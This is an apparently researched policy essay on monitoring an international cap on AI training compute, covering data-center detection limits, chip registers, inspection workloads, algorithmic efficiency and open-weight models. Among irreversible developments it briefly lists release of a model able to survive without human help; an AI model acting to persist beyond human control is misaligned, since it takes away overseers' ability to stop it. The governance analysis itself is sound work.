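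That looks too optimistic for a low cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips did, inspectors check the log, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100e can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Its operator must account for 68% of that computation to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, and 99.7% to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP.

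Some chips are always under repair, and some customers' work is confidential, so 99.7% is a far harder standard to meet than 68%. Switching everything off would still work, but it would make the site useless to its owner and customers. Governments would find it much easier to accept monitoring that let most business continue.

How hard it is to track new chips depends mainly on the number of factories, which is small. An inspector at one of TSMC's packaging plants would do the same job whether the chips went to five developers or fifty. More buyers mean more deliveries to follow, and a violator who needs fewer chips can more easily get them by diverting a shipment. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten find no cluster size at which the method fails. If much simpler chips ever became good enough, secret factories might become feasible, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the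 data centers they supplied.

Experience with export controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. But American controls have mostly restricted who may buy the chips, without requiring inspectors to track each one from the factory to a known building. This smuggling is therefore good evidence that a ban on sales isn't enough, but weaker evidence that a register of chips would fail.

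Undeclared chips are harder to find when more actors own chips, because monitors have more places to search. Smaller sites add to the difficulty because they look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding undeclared chips is the first monitoring task to fail. If monitors track every new chip, however, they need to search only for chips sold before the agreement began.

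### How small a site can searchers find?

People who search for data centers use both documents and physical signs. On satellite images, Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They usually start with a tip. The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and they found a site in Madison County by comparing its buildings with a data center they already knew in Indiana. While searching for a Meta site, they also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

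The same methods work in China, at least for big sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company statements and information about Huawei's chips to estimate that the Inner Mongolian data center has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as part of a wider set of checks for future AI agreements.

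Cooling equipment makes large sites detectable. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and would fit into roughly 2,000 square meters. It needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do.

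A site with 1,000 H100e can be cooled with air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 H100e fits into a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, though it could also belong to a smelter or one of the 137 large cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. A load of 100 kilowatts is one among millions. If a search program checked five million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 5,000 false leads to follow up.

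Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that large sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open-source study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size.

The largest data center the test missed had a capacity of only 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the true detection limit could be about 3,000 H100e instead of 10,000. Intelligence agencies, with better images and other sources, may be able to find even smaller sites. But the limit could be higher for some designs. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centers can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Deliberate concealment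 makes all these estimates less reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100e.

Paper trails help set an upper limit on how much computing power is unaccounted for. Of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, researchers could attribute 15.7 million to a specific company. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is also traceable, which would leave on the order of a million H100e unaccounted for. The total stock has roughly doubled since then, so if the unexplained share has stayed the same, the figure is now about two million. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use by owners who had no reason to announce them.

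### What the limit means for a cap on training

At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100e running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 30% of a 10^26 FLOP run and 30 times a 10^24 FLOP run. The next table applies the same calculation to the caps in current treaty proposals and to 10^26 FLOP. The power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100e.

| Training cap (FLOP) | H100e needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate power | Time needed with 10,000 H100e |
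|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW | 4 weeks |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW | 9½ months |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW | 8 years |

Existing methods could detect violations of a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. To finish such a run in three months, a violator would need a site about three times the detection limit. With a site just below the limit, the run would take most of a year, which would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to learn of it.

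A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, like the one in the MIRI team's proposal, would be hard to monitor. A site with 320 H100e could breach it within 90 days, and satellites have little chance of finding a site that small. The proposal would also have governments monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. No known search method could reliably find clusters that small, so compliance would depend on declarations, records of who bought the chips, and people reporting violations.

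Searches also work best against a single large site. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could split a large run across several data centers, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. Each site would be within the limit, though together they might be well above it. Total undeclared compute then matters more than the size of the largest undeclared site. A million H100e would be enough for about 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP or 3,000 runs of 10^24.

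The detection limit will also change as data centers get more computation from each megawatt, because satellites and utilities detect heat and power use, while a treaty would cap computation. The highest power capacity of any single data center has doubled every ten months and the highest computing capacity every seven, so compute per megawatt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year. A 10-megawatt site with the same chips as Colossus 2 holds about 12,000 H100e. After two more years of growth at that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 24,000, enough for 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

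Huawei's chips use more power for the same amount of computing, which makes them easier to find. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. A Chinese site with 10,000 H100e of Huawei chips would therefore draw about 21 megawatts, well above the limit. With smuggled Nvidia chips, it would draw about half as much.

### The workload compared with arms control

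Existing inspection agencies show roughly how much inspection governments have been willing to support. The figures for the three treaties below are approximate. For AI, the table assumes four visits a year to each site, because with fewer visits a 90-day training run could start and finish between two of them.

| Regime | Places covered | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | A few dozen bases | Up to 18 by each side |
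| Chemical Weapons Convention, industrial plants only | More than 4,000 | About 240 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards | About 1,300 | About 3,000 |
| AI data centers | 500–2,100 | 2,000–8,400 |
| All data centers above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 40,000–120,000 |

Monitoring the known and likely AI data centers would take roughly one to three times as much work as nuclear safeguards, which the IAEA carries out with a few hundred inspectors. Visiting every data center above 0.1 megawatts would take at least thirteen times as many inspections as the IAEA conducts, although most of these buildings have no AI chips and might need only one visit.

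The comparison makes AI monitoring look easier than it would be. New START inspectors counted missiles and warheads, and nuclear inspectors check whether any uranium or plutonium is missing, but a forbidden training run uses up no chips, so counting them wouldn't reveal it. Inspectors would therefore need continuous records from each site, and would visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with the recording equipment. The IAEA already uses cameras and seals in this way, but it doesn't have to interpret what a computer is doing.

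New START could also rely on so few inspections because small violations mattered little. Each side had more than a thousand deployed warheads, so a handful more wouldn't have changed the balance, and each side's satellites would probably have noticed a large buildup. Under an AI treaty, one undetected training run might be enough to cause the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Chemical inspectors visit roughly one plant in twenty each year. That rate may be enough to deter a company, but it would leave most data centers unchecked in any given year.

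AI is easier to monitor in other respects. Advanced chips come from very few factories, whereas uranium ore is found in many countries. A large AI data center takes a year or more to build and needs a power supply that neighbors and utilities notice. Chips, unlike chemicals, can also be designed to help with monitoring. Scher and Thiergart describe chips whose rough location could be verified by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, provided that manufacturers can protect them well enough against tampering.

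New START also shows that an inspection regime can stop for reasons unrelated to its workload. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Throughout this period, the treaty had only two parties and the number of bases to visit hardly changed.

### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

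Scher and Thiergart think monitors should concentrate on chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Inspectors would locate existing chips through declarations and visits, then make sure they stayed there. New chips would be registered at the factory. On this view, more sites would make monitoring more expensive but not impossible, because inspectors would already know where the chips were.

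Governments could keep the cost of monitoring down by requiring owners to move AI chips into large monitored data centers. At 100,000 H100e per site, today's stock of about 37 million H100e would fit in 370 sites. With 20 monitoring staff at each, the system would need about 7,400 people. That would be a large agency, but not an unreasonable one for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

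At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site with 100,000 H100e costs about $3.5 billion. Twenty inspectors at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or 0.14% of the site's capital cost. A site with 1,000 H100e costs about $35 million, so the same team would cost 14% of that each year. Small sites would need much cheaper monitoring, or their owners would have to give up the chips. This difference is a strong reason to consolidate chips in large sites, but universities, hospitals and small cloud companies would have good reasons to object.

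Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty and verification proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only the MIRI team's agreement would move chips into monitored facilities. The others would therefore leave monitors with many small declared sites, and some would depend on technology that isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used, but that inspectors with physical access could often do the same job in the meantime.

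Limiting the connections between groups of chips is one of the simpler technical options. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the links without reading the operator's code, and owners could keep serving customers. The limit would be less useful under a low cap on training compute, because 128 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months.

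Tracking also doesn't solve the problem of chips that owners fail to declare when the agreement begins. Those chips have already left the factories, and sales records are the main way to find them. This is the best argument for starting a register before governments agree on any limit. Sellers could record the location and owner of each new chip now, when most buyers have no reason to lie.

The longer governments wait to reach an agreement, the more chips they will have to trace. At recent growth rates, the chips sold in the seven months before an agreement would make up about half of all chips in existence. If monitors could trace those, they would have to search for undeclared chips only among the older half. If the register then worked, owners of undeclared chips couldn't replace the ones that failed, so the hidden stock would shrink every year.

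## Compute levels and events treated as tipping points

A tipping point for an AI agreement is a level past which the agreement fails unless it uses different tools. For example, if a violator needed so few chips that they fit in an ordinary office building, hiring more inspectors would barely help, and governments would have to control something other than chips. A steady rise in cost is a lesser problem, because governments can hire twice as many inspectors if the number of data centers doubles.

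In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for a compute level treated as a tipping point. Each policy can have its own breaking point. For finding hidden sites, it is about 10,000 H100e.

### No critical number of actors

No analyst appears to have named a number of developers, companies or states above which an agreement would fail. Koopmanschap and Barten measure breaking points in FLOP and in chips per site. They expect more actors to become capable of a violation as the compute it requires falls, but they treat this mainly as a reason enforcement would cost more. Barrett's treaty models produce a maximum number of members, but that number depends on payoffs that nobody has estimated for AI.

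*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) comes closest to a list of tipping points. It describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its proposed agreement. Under geopolitical changes, he notes that if AI development spread to more places, there would be more actors to satisfy, but he gives no number. He thinks nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, and that governments may learn the limit only after exceeding it, so he advises them to act early.

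That advice is sensible if the early measures have few downsides, as Barnett thinks. But not knowing where the tipping point is doesn't mean it is close. People could have made the same argument in 2023 and will probably still be able to make it in 2030.

Barnett also rates how hard each development would be to reverse. He considers five almost impossible to undo: continued progress in algorithms, a new and more efficient way of building AI, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can survive without human help. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and a government's refusal to admit inspectors as reversible. By these ratings, growth in the number of chip owners is easier to reverse than the release of one dangerous model. Talk of a ban could increase the number of untracked chips, because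 governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips in advance.

### The caps in four proposals

Four treaty proposals specify caps on training. They are the agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table uses the figures collected in *How to Catch a GPU*, with speed limits converted to H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

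| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Approval or license above | Limits on computing speed | Developers already past the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | Probably more than 20 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | 15 to 20 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 | None known |
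| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 | None known |

The developer counts are rough. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list and the seven likely or possible entrants since then have almost certainly all passed 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates compute for three of those entrants: 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a speculative 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Smaller labs can also afford a 10^24 FLOP run, which costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. The licenses that Miotti and Aguirre propose would reach the same 15 to 20 developers as Al Ramiah's ban. Scher and colleagues would require approval starting at 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $14,000, so the requirement could cover hundreds of companies and university groups.

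Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous model, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. Several strong models were trained with only a little more compute than the cap allows, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

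The proposed limit of 16 H100s fits the ban at 10^24 FLOP well, because 16 H100s at 40% utilization would need about five years to perform that much computation. They would need only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the approval requirement begins, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could easily ignore that requirement. Scher (2025) put the limit at eight H100s in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk about an earlier draft of the proposal. He hoped that the price, then $200,000 to $300,000 for eight, would confine ownership mostly to companies, which usually obey reporting laws.

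Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals both set a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but they differ in how quickly a developer could reach it. If Miotti's speed limit applies to all the computing power a developer uses for one run, the largest legal cluster would need eight years to reach the cap, compared with nine and a half months under Aguirre's proposal. On that reading, Miotti's speed limit would hold a one-year run to about 10^26 FLOP, so it would affect developers long before the cap did.

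### How fast the required compute falls

Wherever the cap is set, better algorithms and data gradually let developers do more with less compute. To measure this, researchers often choose a benchmark score, find the least compute any model had used to reach it at different dates, and calculate how fast that amount fell.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls vary widely. A standard 2024 estimate, listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that it halved every 8.4 months, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of a tenfold fall per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses only models from 2023 to 2025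 and finds a median of 16-fold a year across capability levels, or 60-fold when averaged with subjective weights. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6-fold a year if data and model size stay the same.

| Estimate | Fall in required compute per year | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 10 years |
| 2024 estimate | 2.7-fold | 4.7 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 years |
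| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 13 to 20 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the progress. MIRI's figures include post-training and measure how fast followers match an existing capability. The first model to reach a level may have used far more compute than it needed, so the next few can bring the requirement down very quickly. The data are also thin, and Epoch AI mentions trend lines through a handful of models that implied a 30,000-fold fall in required compute per year.

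The cost of running models gives a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that efficiency gains cut the price of achieving a given benchmark score to about a third each year, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. This figure is for running models, not training them, but it is at least compatible with the lower estimates.

These rates might not continue under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an older type of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind current language models. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements help mainly in larger runs, a cap on the size of runs would also slow the measured gains, and someone training in secret on a small cluster would benefit less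 than the trend suggests. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, one-millionth of Scher's cap, so a negotiator could not rely on this effect.

Distilling large models into small ones could keep the rate high. An early example, DistilBERT, retained 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. A cap would stop developers from training larger models to distill, but it would not remove existing ones.

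### What a threefold fall does to a cap

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows the hardware needed for a 90-day run at 40% utilization and the cost of renting it at a constant $2 per chip-hour.

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 32,000 | $140 million |
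| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | $47 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | $16 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | $5 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | $1.7 million |

The requirement falls to 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years, but after only one year the necessary site shrinks to about the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the site reaches that size in six months and the requirement reaches 10^24 FLOP in two years.

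A cap of 10^26 FLOP would keep this capability out of reach for almost no time, because any improvement in efficiency would bring the compute it requires below the cap. A cap of 10^24 would hold for about four years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and two years if it improved tenfold. The delay depends on how far the cap is below the dangerous level and how fast efficiency improves, and negotiators would have to guess both the level and the rate.

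Governments could lower the cap as the requirement falls, but they would also have to lower the limit on cluster size. Scher and colleagues assume the threefold rate and point out that the size of cluster to monitor would also shrink threefold a year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would fall to a single chip after two and a half years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

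That is a tipping point in the full sense, because inspecting data centers would no longer prevent the capability from spreading. They propose restricting research that reduces the computing power needed for training. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to this research, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Developers could use only approved methods in the smaller runs that the agreement allows. These restrictions would have to begin long before consumer computers were powerful enough, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is widely known.

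Algorithmic progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of normal progress. A cap set at a tenth of the dangerous level could still work after one such discovery but not after two, and the agreement's members might have little warning of either.

### Models that are already trained

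A violator doesn't need to train a model if someone else publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable one. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. Its earlier measurement was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening since October 2025.

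The gap is somewhat longer for hacking skills, which matter more to a treaty than average performance. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Nearly every capability of a closed model may therefore be available to anyone within about half a year, unless the few developers that publish the best open models stop.

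Running a published model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. An H100 has at least 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them, which together rent for about $26 an hour, can hold such a model. That is fewer than the 16 that would trigger monitoring in Scher's agreement. Scher and colleagues accept this because they don't consider today's models catastrophically dangerous. If a published model were that dangerous, their agreement would need a much lower chip limit on the day the model was released.

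Barnett thinks that if a model of this kind existed, even unreleased, a ban on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to watch what people do with models. Developers make many copies of a model's weights across many chips during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. The most consequential tipping point could therefore occur inside a single company, without any change in the number of developers.

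### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two practices that affect a treaty differently. Large companies can connect their own data centers for a single training run, and volunteers or small firms can pool their chips over the internet.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites. Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Spreading a run this way would make inspections harder, because no single building would hold all of it, but it would not add new actors.

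Training over the internet could add many holders of computing power to the count. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train if the chips exchanged updates after every step, as they normally do. A method called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by a factor of up to 500 by letting each site train independently for up to 500 steps before merging the results. The merged model is slightly worse, and the gap grows with the number of sites. A developer would need 1.5 times as much compute to get the same result with eight sites, and might need six times as much with 10,000.

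The largest training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. In December 2025 they used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1,000 times less than Grok 4's training. Epoch AI thinks the bandwidth problem is solvable but doubts that these networks can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

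Although these networks are far from the frontier, they are not far from the lowest proposed cap. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed it would pass 10^24 FLOP in 13 days.

A deliberate violator could also keep each cluster under the size limit. If splitting the work between clusters caused no losses, 20 clusters of 16 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If the losses follow the pattern above, a run of equal quality would take about 40 clusters, which would cost around $20 million at Scher's price of $500,000 each. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit or asking internet providers to look for the traffic between clusters. He concedes that a competent adversary might hide that traffic.

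### Chips from outside today's supply chain

Chip production is changing more slowly. Scher estimated in 2025 that about three factories make the processor dies for nearly all AI chips, though he called this speculative. China is the main alternative. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Chinese chip was about a third as fast as the best Western one in 2025, up from roughly a tenth in 2018. They expected China to stay at least one generation behind for the next few years. Over 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

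An agreement that left out Chinese chip factories would fail at any of the proposed caps, even if those factories never improved. Huawei aimed to make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, which in theory could perform about 10^28 FLOP a year. At 20% utilization, that is enough for 20 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, or 2,000 runs of 10^24. Including the Chinese factories would still leave only a small number of places to inspect. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, so hidden factories look like the most distant of these problems.

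### More followers or a longer lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of improvements that make training cheaper. More actors can reach a given level of capability, and the developers with the most compute can use the same improvements to move further ahead.

In the threefold example, a follower will eventually be able to match today's leading model with 10^24 FLOP. If the leaders start at 10^26 FLOP and their largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year, a rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives, they will by then be training with almost 10^29 FLOP, and their advantage in compute over the follower will have grown from 100-fold to 85,000-fold.

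Whether that lead makes anyone safer depends on what the treaty is for. If a capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, is dangerous in anyone's hands, the number of actors who can reach it matters most. A leader with a much stronger model could perhaps defend everyone else. Scher and colleagues argue against relying on this, because for some weapons attack is much cheaper than defense. Even where defense would eventually win, they expect a dangerous period before everyone has it in place.

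If governments mainly fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, the leaders matter more than the followers. Followers several years behind may cause problems, but they don't change the balance between Washington and Beijing, so a treaty between those two could still work if the technology spread quite widely. MIRI's concern is superintelligence, which it thinks would be catastrophic whoever built it. Both effects therefore matter, because the leaders may build it first, but followers could still build it later despite a pause.

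A cap on training compute would stop the leaders from scaling up, but they and the developers behind them could still use better methods. The cap's effect would then depend on how much the best legal model improves each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this as the gain in capability at fixed training compute. The median is 0.4 units a year on its scale, but the estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6. That 16-fold range is too wide to predict with much confidence how long a given cap would keep models below a given capability level.

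### Does training compute still track danger?

All these calculations depend on training compute being a reasonable guide to what a model can do, which the researcher Sara Hooker disputes. She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and expects fixed thresholds to fail. The same paper lists ways around a threshold, including distillation, extra computation when the model answers, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

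Heim and Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute remains useful as a first filter. A regulator can use it to select models for closer examination and then judge the danger by other means.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives Hooker's objection a good deal of support. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 have capability scores of 147 and 148, but Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months later, used about 86 times less compute. GPT-5 scored 150 with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the estimate for Grok 4 would have to be about 86 times too high to close the gap with Kimi K2.5.

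xAI's heavy spending on reinforcement learning probably explains part of this, because a FLOP spent there may not buy the same improvement as one spent on the original training. Epoch AI says there isn't enough public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. A single total that adds both kinds of training together has therefore become harder to interpret.

The filter still works if it is low enough. Besides Kimi K2.5, at least three models released between July and December 2025 came within five points of GPT-5 with less than 10^25 FLOP, using an estimated 4.2 to 4.8 × 10^24. A filter at 10^24 FLOP would have caught all four models, which fall below the 10^25 FLOP at which Miotti and Aguirre would start to require licenses. The lower filter would give regulators more developers to deal with, many of them harmless, but they can plan for the extra work.

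A mistake in a compute threshold is harder to correct when the threshold is a treaty's cap than when it is a regulator's filter. A regulator that misses a dangerous model can add it to the list later, as the European Commission can by designation. If a treaty's cap is too high, its members may learn of the mistake only after a dangerous model has been built.

Inference-time compute is less of a gap than it first appears. Barnett points out that a model that becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of compute per answer will need a large cluster, which inspectors may already be monitoring. They would then have to check what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. A model that is dangerous on 13 chips would escape that check too, and its training compute would matter little by then.
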